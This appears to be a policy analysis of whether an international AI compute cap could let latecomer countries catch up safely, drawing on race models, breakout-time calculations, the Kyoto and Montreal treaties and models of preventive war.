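A world total of computing power is a reasonable measure for harms such as fraud, which increase with the number of copies in use, but a poor one for loss of control, which a single system might cause. A thousand training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP add up to the same total as one run of 10²⁷, but produce a thousand small models instead of one very large one.

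### A danger set by the most capable system

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built in any country would threaten everyone. If they are right, the world's risk depends on the highest capability any system has reached, and a country below that level can improve without adding to the risk.

Suppose the world's best models were xAI's Grok 4, with a capability score of 147, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with 145. If AI became dangerous at 160, Moonshot could safely catch up with xAI, and both companies could go somewhat further. If AI became dangerous at 140, the freeze would already have failed. Holding Moonshot at 145 would achieve nothing, and both companies would have to withdraw their models.

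A rule that lets latecomers reach the leader's level is safe only if that level is safe. Plan A sets one ceiling for everyone, which avoids the problem if governments choose the right ceiling. MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets owners keep larger models they have already trained. This exemption makes sense only while those models are safe.

Governments would have to choose the ceiling without knowing where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues say researchers have no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. If the ceiling were too high, the first model to reach it would create the danger. Letting other countries reach it would increase the danger only if the danger also depended on how many countries had such models.

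### A danger that grows with the number of holders

If each holder of advanced AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent with two holders and 9.6 per cent with ten. Over ten years it is 18 per cent with two holders and 63 per cent with ten. Letting latecomers reach the ceiling would then increase the risk even if none exceeded it.

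More holders also make it harder to stop in an emergency, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI. If each holder had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to halt after a warning sign, two holders would both agree 81 per cent of the time, but ten would all agree only 35 per cent.

The disaster risks would not be independent if developers shared a flawed training method. If half of each holder's 1 per cent yearly risk came from a shared flaw that would cause trouble everywhere at once, and half from the holder's own mistakes, the yearly risk with ten holders would be 5.4 per cent instead of 9.6. If the shared flaw accounted for all of each holder's risk, ten holders would be no more dangerous than one. Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would push developers towards the same methods. Extra holders would then add less risk, but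 a flaw in those methods would affect every country.

Newcomers could also be less careful than existing holders. If two holders each have a yearly risk of 1 per cent and eight newcomers each have a yearly risk of 3 per cent, the combined yearly risk is 23 per cent. In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI warns that if only some countries join, the most cautious developers will slow down while reckless ones continue.

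A country becomes a holder in this sense when it can train an advanced model, or when it has a copy of the weights that nobody else can monitor. Buying chips to run an approved model in an inspected data centre does not make it a holder. An allowance for running models could therefore give latecomers much of the benefit with little of this risk. Once a model's weights are public, a cap can no longer limit the number of holders.

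### Whether more competitors take more risks

Competition may also change how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

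Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (en)

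The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ ÷ (en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A higher μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk both when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for a hostile race in which cutting corners helps a team win (e = 1, μ = 1) and a friendlier one in which capability matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 5).

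| What teams know | Hostile, 2 teams | Hostile, 5 teams | Friendlier, 2 teams | Friendlier, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is the friendlier race in which each team knows only its own capability. In that race, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

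A catch-up allowance could also reduce enmity between teams. In the version of the model where teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from two teams to five leaves it unchanged if enmity falls by 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

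The size of the lead matters when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90 per cent. This supports Anthropic's argument that a close race tempts developers to cut corners, and counts against Plan A, which would make research public and narrow the gap between developers.

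Plan A predicts that openness will instead reduce racing, by exposing unsafe shortcuts. The race model can't settle whether it would, because the model has no regulators and treats each team's capability as fixed before the race. It also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although customers will pay for AI that reliably follows instructions. Its results are deduced from assumptions, so they don't show how much risk real developers would take.

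The model describes a race that somebody can win. If governments enforce a ceiling, nobody gains by being the first to pass it, so the model is most relevant to what happens if the ceiling fails. Catch-up growth can be safe while a freeze holds and still make its collapse more dangerous, because the race would resume with more teams, closer together and perhaps better informed about each other.

### Breakout time

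Breakout time is how long a country that abandons a cap would need to reach the forbidden level with the chips it already has. The table uses the formula for the length of a training run, assuming that H100s work at 40 per cent of their rated speed and that the forbidden level is a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8 years |
| 100,000 | just under 10 months |
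| 1.7 million (China now) | 17 days |
| 12.3 million (United States now) | 2.4 days |

The national figures assume that all of a country's chips could work together as one cluster, so a real breakout would take longer. Even so, they show that the leaders could quickly break a cap that limits only training.

Convergence would lengthen the leader's breakout time and shorten everyone else's. To keep breakout time at D days or more, a country could hold no more than

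N = F ÷ (D × r × 86,400)

chips, where F is the size of the forbidden run and r the useful operations each chip performs per second. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a breakout time of one year, the answer is about 79,000. Full convergence at today's world total would give each country about two H100-equivalents per thousand people, so every country with more than about 38 million people would exceed 79,000. There are about 40 such countries. The United States' breakout time would rise from 2.4 days to 41, but India's would fall to ten days.

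Whether a given breakout time is safe depends on how quickly other countries could react. The requirement is

breakout time > time to detect the violation + time to stop it

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that any agreement that leaves AI chips in existence makes breakout too easy. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to stop a breakout. MIRI adds that if other countries have their own chips and doubt that they can stop a violator, they may abandon the agreement and race too. A catch-up allowance would put more countries in a position to race.

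Hidden chips can also shorten breakout time. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent is about 171,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 170 days if someone brought them all together. Plan A replies that a secret project could not keep up with the open ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Plan A's reply is good if the worry is that a cheat will dominate everyone else, but it is weaker if one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster, because a secret project could build one without being ahead of anyone.

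### Domination by one country

Convergence directly reduces the danger that one country will dominate the rest. The United States now has 2.6 times as much computing power as all other countries combined. If convergence proceeded at an even pace, the other countries would together have 1.6 times as much as the United States by the halfway point. On the convergence date, India and China would have the largest shares, at about 18 and 17 per cent of the total, and a coalition of the other countries would have more than either.

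Dividing chips between countries, even equally, would not stop a company or a small group from dominating. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold power over it. They propose to prevent this with an agreement that stops anyone from building a superintelligence, even though they count the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks.

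Convergence also helps only if parity is better than the current American lead. Both Anthropic and Phillips-Robins et al. fear an AI-powered Chinese government more than they fear that lead, so catch-up growth for China would increase the danger they care about most.

Limiting the number of holders can conflict with reducing domination. In the earlier example, going from two holders to ten raised the yearly risk of disaster by 7.6 percentage points. Spreading AI that widely would make the world safer only if it reduced the yearly risk from domination and war by more than that. If each holder's risk were 0.1 per cent, the reduction would need to exceed only 0.8 points. MIRI's research agenda describes a similar trade-off without numbers. It rates an American national project as low-risk for misuse by rogue actors, since few would have the technology, but high-risk for war, loss of control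 and lasting authoritarian rule.

### Which danger each proposal addresses

Supporters of the main proposals worry about different dangers, which explains much of their disagreement over catch-up growth. The last column is an inference from their stated reasons.

| Proposal | Danger its supporters stress | Does catch-up growth fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction and convergence | The world total of emissions | Yes, because leaders cut as latecomers grow |
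| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence built by anyone | Yes, up to the training limit, if inspectors can prevent a breakout |
| *AI 2040* | Extinction or an irreversible concentration of power | Yes, up to a ceiling that is safe |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Competing developers in a hurry | Only through a shared laboratory |
| Anthropic, Phillips-Robins and colleagues | An authoritarian government in the lead | For allies, but not for China |

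The fear that anyone might build superintelligence justifies limiting training and research, but it does not by itself justify freezing national chip stocks at their present sizes. Anyone who wanted to keep latecomers' stocks small would have to argue that larger stocks would make latecomers' breakout times too short, or that the present leader ought to stay ahead. The breakout argument applies to American chips at least as strongly as to anyone else's.

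### How better methods enlarge a fixed allowance

A limit on FLOP or chips holds capability still only if training methods stop improving. If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, an allowance of A FLOP is worth

A × gⁿ

of today's FLOP after n years. With g at 3, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at MIRI's limit would after four years produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, nearly four times GPT-4's estimated training run. A latecomer allowed only a tenth of the FLOP it needed to reach a capability ceiling would get there in just over two years without a larger allowance, and would then pass it.

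Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think it would be wrong to monitor them even if governments could.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress can be much less steady than a threefold gain each year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026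 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These figures don't give a value for g, because loss also falls when companies use more computing power.

Forum user gw (2026) has a less alarming explanation for the faster pace. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused computing power all at once. If so, the pace may not last. But a sudden jump would still be a problem for a catch-up schedule, because regulators might not have time to lower the allowances. An older example, from Scher and colleagues, is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

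A developer can already stay within MIRI's limit and match a model that exceeds it. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for around $500,000. Magic put its run at about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft would have allowed that run only with inspectors' approval, and would have banned DeepSeek's. The comparison measured how well the models predict text, so it doesn't show that Magic's would be equally good after further training.

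Better data also contributes to these gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The result may not hold for much larger runs, but it suggests that an agreement restricting only research on algorithms would miss a large part of the progress.

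Shared methods may help latecomers less than leaders, because some work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a latecomer trained at the smaller size and a leader at the larger, publishing the method would widen the gap between them by a factor of 3.6. A low training limit for everyone would prevent this, since nobody could do the larger run.

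### Measuring a capability ceiling

Governments could avoid constantly revising FLOP limits by capping capability instead, but they would need a measure that developers could not easily evade. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough.

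Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A ceiling on loss alone would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

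Lorica adds Anthropic's concerns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would give them time to find better ways to train. Latecomers at the ceiling would have the same opportunity. Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different families of models are hard to compare, because they depend on the training data and how each model divides text into tokens. Inspectors would face that problem whenever they compared an American model with a Chinese one.

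Tests of what finished models can do would cover every stage of training, but they go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. An agreement would therefore need rules that officials could change quickly. MIRI's draft would let its technical body immediately adjust the FLOP limits, the allowed size of unmonitored clusters and the list of banned research for 30 days unless the council objected.

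### Conditions for a compatible schedule

The table below lists the conditions under which catch-up growth is compatible with a freeze, and the findings that would show each condition holds. Both are inferences from the dangers described above.

| Condition | Findings that would support it |
|---|---|
| Leaders and latecomers are all below the dangerous level | Independent testers find that models at the ceiling cannot automate AI research or help build weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors confirm that nobody is running stronger ones |
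| Allowances fall as training methods improve | Regulators measure every year how much FLOP a fixed capability takes, and their forecasts stay within the safety margin |
| Others can stop a breakout in time | In exercises, inspectors detect a staged violation and governments agree on a response well within the shortest breakout time |
| New holders add less risk than greater equality removes | Newcomers match the leaders in security tests and have few serious incidents |
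| Leaders cut as latecomers grow, where the harm depends on the total | Inspectors' counts of national stocks add up to the agreed world total |

The requirement that everyone be below the dangerous level may already be unmet, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If testers found that current models could automate most of that research, the leaders would have to withdraw or restrict those models before others could safely catch up.

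Breakout time is the hardest condition to reconcile with growth in national chip stocks. To keep its breakout time at one year, a country can hold at most about 79,000 H100-equivalents today. If methods became three times as efficient over the next year, that limit would fall to about 26,000, while a catch-up schedule would let the country buy more. India would need 109,000 chips to give everyone basic use of a good existing model, which is more than even today's limit.

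Chips that could run approved models but not train new ones would remove most of this conflict. Scher and colleagues want members of their agreement to develop tamper-resistant chip controls that can distinguish running models from training them, with inspectors at the data centres until the controls are ready. If a government that possessed the chips could not defeat the controls, latecomers could increase their stocks without shortening their breakout times.

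## Whether countries would accept a catch-up schedule and keep to it

A schedule designed to be safe would still fail if the leading countries refused to sign it or abandoned it halfway. The climate and ozone treaties are the best evidence on both risks. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and American politicians blamed the exemption for developing countries. By contrast, every country joined the ozone treaty, and almost all developing countries met their delayed deadlines for CFCs. But neither treaty limited something that military rivals were competing over.

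### The Senate's conditions for a climate treaty

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), which set two conditions for signing a climate agreement. The agreement had to commit developing countries to "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their emissions in the same period as rich ones, and it could not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was only advisory, but treaties need the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and never asked the Senate to approve it.

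President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. He objected that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). That figure was roughly the exempt countries' share of the world's population. They produced about 40 per cent of the world's emissions in 1990, according to Sari's *Developing Country Participation* (2005).

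The exemption was therefore a major reason for the American refusal, but not the only one. Bush also cited electricity prices, dependence on coal and what he considered incomplete science. Even if China and India had accepted targets, Kyoto's opponents could have argued that it cost too much.

The Senate's first condition also left latecomers more room than the 95–0 vote suggests. A commitment to "limit" emissions could have let a country's emissions rise to a ceiling, as long as the ceiling applied from the start. In 1988 the Senate had voted 83–0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries delay compliance until a set date, subject to a cap.

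On the last night at Kyoto, the chairman dropped the article on voluntary targets. American negotiators had backed it and said that Congress would not accept the protocol without it. According to Sari, there was time to agree on only one of two disputed provisions, and the chairman kept the Clean Development Mechanism, which gives credits for projects in developing countries.

Developing countries had reasons to resist. If they made their cheapest cuts early, they would have only expensive ones left when they took on targets later. They also doubted that the promised aid would arrive, because development aid had fallen since the 1992 Rio conference. CSE India's *Look who's talking!* replied to Bush that the "population centres" he named contributed little to global warming. The argument was stronger for India than for China, which already produced about a seventh of the world's carbon dioxide.

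The Kyoto Protocol could start without the United States, which accounted for 25 per cent of world carbon dioxide emissions by Sari's figures. A cap on AI chips would need the United States from the start, because it has most of the chips. American politicians would probably judge a catch-up allowance mainly by what it required of China. An allowance with a ceiling and an end date would have a better chance of being accepted than an open exemption.

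### China's emissions after 1997

In 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, China emitted about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, or 14.6 per cent of the world total, according to the China Data website. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that world emissions will be about 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, and People's Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026) puts China's share at 32 per cent. These figures imply that China's emissions have grown about 3.5-fold since 1997, to 12 billion tonnes, and that this growth accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the world's increase.

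It is harder to say how much of that growth the exemption caused. Kyoto placed no limit on China, so it did nothing to slow the growth directly. But China opposed even voluntary targets in 1997 and was very unlikely to sign a treaty that stopped it from industrialising. Without the exemption, China would probably have stayed out of the treaty or accepted a target too loose to have much effect.

China had no Kyoto target, but its emissions may now have stopped growing. Carbon Brief reports that they are projected to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026, while India's are projected to rise by 4.4 per cent. Renewable energy and electric vehicles account for much of the change in China, and these cheap substitutes have probably done more to curb its emissions than a binding limit could have done in 1997.

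An exemption would do its damage much sooner in AI than in climate. Chinese emissions took 29 years to grow 3.5-fold, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown by almost that much every year. Climate negotiators could hope to correct a loose arrangement in the next treaty, but if an AI treaty left a large country without a ceiling, that country's stock might exceed the capped stock within two years.

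### How the bound countries performed

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for 2008 to 2012, according to the final data in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits or allowances from elsewhere.

Much of this success required little effort. Together the countries beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", surplus allowances like those Russia gained when its economy collapsed. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have shrunk by about 1 billion tonnes, but the group would still have met its limit.

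Countries that found their Kyoto Protocol targets difficult could leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. A country in breach was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but nobody could force it to accept a target for that period. According to AirClim (2025), a Swedish environmental group, countries with binding targets accounted for 38 per cent of world emissions when governments adopted the protocol, but only 11 per cent when they agreed on the second period. Japan and Russia did not take on new targets. The high rate of compliance is therefore partly a result of which countries stayed.

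Researchers disagree about how much the targets themselves reduced emissions, because countries that accept targets might have cut emissions anyway. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to isolate the targets' effect by using membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of a country's willingness to join treaties in general. They estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in the bound countries by 7 per cent. According to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Nada Maamoun also found a reduction of about 7 per cent by comparing the bound countries' emissions with an estimate of what they would have emitted without the protocol.

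Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, compared the largest emitters with binding Kyoto targets to weighted combinations of other countries and American states that had followed similar emissions paths. They found very little evidence of a reduction. The latest study, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* by Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), found that ratifying Kyoto reduced emissions. But it treats every country as having ratified, which is wrong for the United States, and ratification placed no limit on developing countries, so the study is weak evidence about binding targets. The best reading of the four studies is that Kyoto produced a modest cut in some countries and perhaps almost none in the largest.

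### Emissions that moved to other countries

Leakage occurs when a limit in one place causes emissions to rise somewhere else. A steel company might close a factory in a country with a target and import steel from a country without one. The first country's official emissions fall, but its carbon footprint may not, because the footprint counts the emissions from making everything its people consume.

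Aichele and Felbermayr found that domestic emissions in the bound countries fell by 7 per cent, but the countries' carbon footprints did not fall, and imported emissions rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic ones. If these estimates are right, trade cancelled most or all of the domestic cut.

Unequal coverage directly causes leakage, but coverage was unequal both because developing countries were exempt and because the United States refused to join. The total increase in imports from China is a poor measure of leakage because companies had other reasons to move production there, including low wages and China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

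AI computing could move even more easily than steelmaking, because a developer can use chips in another country over the internet, as Chinese companies already do. If a cap limited chips in the United States and exempted India, American companies could build data centers in India and run the same models there.

A ceiling for latecomers would limit this leakage. Under contraction and convergence, a chip that an American company placed in India would count against India's allowance, and the world total could not rise. India might then object that foreign companies were using up its right to grow. Counting chips against the country whose companies control them could prevent that, but inspectors would need to trace subsidiaries and rental contracts.

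### Developing countries' record under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol had a much better record. Developing countries had to end their use of CFCs by 2010, and almost all did, apart from small exempt medical uses. China closed its last ordinary CFC factories in July 2007, two and a half years early. Some of the first serious breaches came from countries that were given no extra time. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories by the end of 2000.

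Money helped persuade latecomers both to join and to comply. China and India stayed out of the original treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. In its first three decades the fund approved about $4 billion for projects in developing countries. One agreement gave China $150 million to shut down its CFC production in stages.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $4 billion would buy roughly 130,000 H100 chips, about 4 per cent of what countries other than the United States and China already have. Governments could afford a fund that paid for inspectors and basic access to models, but compensating a major power for giving up frontier AI would cost far more.

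The most serious known breach came after the deadline. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

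In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind. They found that emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This growth accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Two studies published in 2021 showed that by 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2018 average.

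This is encouraging evidence that a large developing country will correct a breach after others expose it. But the episode involved private manufacturers breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain from protecting them. A secret AI project would more likely belong to the government or have its support.

Detection was also slow, with scientists publishing their evidence about five years after the increase began. That was soon enough to protect most of the ozone layer's recovery, but 100,000 hidden H100s could break an AI cap in under ten months, by the earlier estimate of breakout times. CFC-11 also mixes into the atmosphere, where scientists in other countries can measure it, while inspectors would have to find the actual chips.

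### Why the ozone treaty did better

CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made most of them, and those companies could sell the replacements. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), also cites an official estimate that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs even if the United States acted alone. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cites a cost to the United States of $325 billion and a benefit of $12 billion.

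These figures suggest that senators accepted the ozone treaty's special terms for latecomers because the treaty was a good bargain for the United States anyway. Opinion on an AI cap would depend even more on contested estimates. People who think uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would see an enormous benefit in stopping it, while those who think that unlikely would mainly see the loss of a valuable technology with no close substitute. Specialised systems for medicine or translation could replace some uses of frontier models, but not the military advantage they provide.

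The ozone treaty also barred members from buying controlled chemicals from non-members and, after a transitional period, from selling to them. A country that stayed out would find it harder to obtain the chemicals and to export goods that depended on them. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

A similar rule could work well for AI chips because they come from few suppliers. MIRI's draft already contains one. It would put strong pressure on a country like Brazil, but less on China, which can make some of its own chips. It could not restrain the United States unless Taiwan and the other suppliers were willing to enforce it against their main security partner.

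The delay also had a fixed end date, which was useful because companies in industrialised countries knew when their competitors in developing countries would lose access to CFCs, and companies in developing countries knew that any new factory using CFCs would have a short life. Under Kyoto, by contrast, exempt countries could keep investing in coal without knowing when, or whether, a limit would come.

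### How rarely countries changed group

Special treatment was hard to end whenever the country receiving it had to consent. In 1998 the parties to the climate convention added six European countries to Annex I, four of them formed when Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia broke up. Malta followed in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, after both had joined the European Union. Kazakhstan volunteered for Annex I duties under Kyoto but never had a binding target in force. Singapore, South Korea and the rich Gulf states stayed outside Annex I.

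Few countries changed groups under the ozone treaty either. Slovenia and Romania gave up developing-country status, while South Korea and Singapore kept it. This mattered less because the developing group also had fixed phase-out dates, so a country that grew rich in the 1990s and stayed in the group still had to stop using CFCs in 2010.

In 2023 the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act" (Perlo, 2025, *After Paris*). The bill would have told American diplomats to oppose developing-country treatment for China in international organisations, but the Senate did not pass it. China has kept the developing-country label, but in September 2025 it announced its first target for an absolute cut in greenhouse gas emissions across its whole economy, of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035.

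An AI agreement would work better if it did not label countries as developed or developing. It could instead end a country's growth allowance when the country's chip stock reaches a given number of H100-equivalents, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. China would never have to declare itself developed, and the United States would not need China's consent to end the allowance. Negotiators would have to set the threshold in the original treaty, before anyone knows exactly which countries will cross it first.

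### When a declining power prefers to fight

Under a catch-up schedule, the leading country would also be helping to create a stronger rival. The rising country can promise not to exploit its future strength, but Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know this promise will be worthless once that country is strong. The declining country may therefore attack while it still has the advantage, even though both would prefer a reliable agreement to war.

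Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turns this into a general condition. Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 each year. If they fight, the rising country wins all of it with probability p, and the war permanently destroys a fraction d of its value. By fighting now, the declining country can expect a yearly value of

(1 − p)(1 − d)

If it waits, the rising country's chance of winning increases by Δ. The rising country can then demand at least (p + Δ)(1 − d), because it could expect that much from a war. The most the declining country can keep is

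1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

The first amount is larger than the second when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If the shift in power is larger than what both countries would save by avoiding war, and they care enough about the future, the declining country will fight. Even if the rising country offered everything it had this year, it could not compensate the declining one for the years that followed.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value, so d is 0.2, and the latecomer's chance of winning would rise from 30 to 70 per cent. If it rose in a single step, Δ would be 0.4 and the left side would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the leader would fight. If it rose in ten yearly steps of 0.04, the left side would be only 0.032 at each step, far below the 0.2 that a war would destroy.

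A very patient leader might still fight, because it would look past the yearly steps to the end of the schedule. By waiting ten years, the latecomer could reach a position worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If governments value next year's benefits at 99 per cent of this year's, that position is worth about 0.51 today. The leader could then keep at most 0.49, less than the 0.56 it could expect by fighting now. At 90 per cent, the latecomer's future position is worth only about 0.20 today, which leaves the leader enough to make a bargain possible. A single large step would lead to war in either case.

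Under an AI cap, the leader could also respond by leaving the agreement and racing ahead, or by sabotaging the latecomer's data centres. The same reasoning applies if d counts everything the two sides would lose, including the risk that a race ends in disaster. The leader fights only if the shift in power, Δ, is greater than d ÷ (1 − d), which is 0.25 when d is 0.2. If both governments thought a race would destroy half of what they valued, the threshold would be 1, and no shift in power could make racing worthwhile. A catch-up schedule would therefore be much easier to sustain if governments agreed that AI was dangerous.

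Domestic politics can undermine a bargain too. In another version of Powell's model, the group in power chooses conflict even though it harms the country, because winning improves its chance of staying in office. A ten-year schedule would span at least two American presidential elections. A candidate could promise to stop giving up the country's lead, so a latecomer would have to consider that before relying on later American cuts.

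### How fast convergence would shift power

The convergence formula can be used to check whether yearly changes in power would be small. China's share of the combined American and Chinese stock of computing power, a crude measure of power, would rise from 12 per cent at the start to 80 per cent at full convergence. The table shows the largest change in that share in any one year if w rises evenly. It also shows the chance that the agreement lasts to the end if it has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a figure invented for illustration.

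| Length of schedule | Largest yearly rise in China's share | Chance of lasting to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33 percentage points | 77% |
| 10 years | 20 percentage points | 60% |
| 20 years | 12 percentage points | 36% |

The largest change always comes in the last year, when the American stock is already small and each cut changes the ratio more. The five-year schedule would exceed the 25-point threshold from the earlier example, and the ten-year schedule would come close. Equal yearly changes in the number of chips can therefore cause much larger shifts in relative power in some years than in others.

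Ending the catch-up once China and the United States had equal stocks of chips would remove the most dangerous part of the schedule. On the ten-year schedule, the largest yearly rise would fall from 20 to 9 points. The United States would also have less to fear from the end of the schedule, since it would finish level with China rather than far behind. China would have to give up the extra chips it would have received under equal shares per person.

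Equality would not remove every reason to attack. Powell shows that bargaining also breaks down if moving first gives too large an advantage. If a country's chance of winning rises by f when it attacks first and falls by f when its rival does, the condition is

2f(1 − d) > d

With d at 0.2, war follows if f, the advantage from moving first, exceeds 0.125. Two equal countries would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning without that advantage, so war follows if moving first raises a country's chance above 62.5 per cent. Under an AI cap, breakout times of a few days could create such an advantage. Inspections that quickly exposed a violation would reduce it by giving the other country time to respond.

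Powell also discusses a more hopeful result for gradual concessions, from a model by James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that itself provides military power. The weaker side can keep making small concessions without war, provided each changes military strength only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass that controls a border, causes a sudden jump in strength. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the value at stake, only a relatively large jump is sure to cause war.

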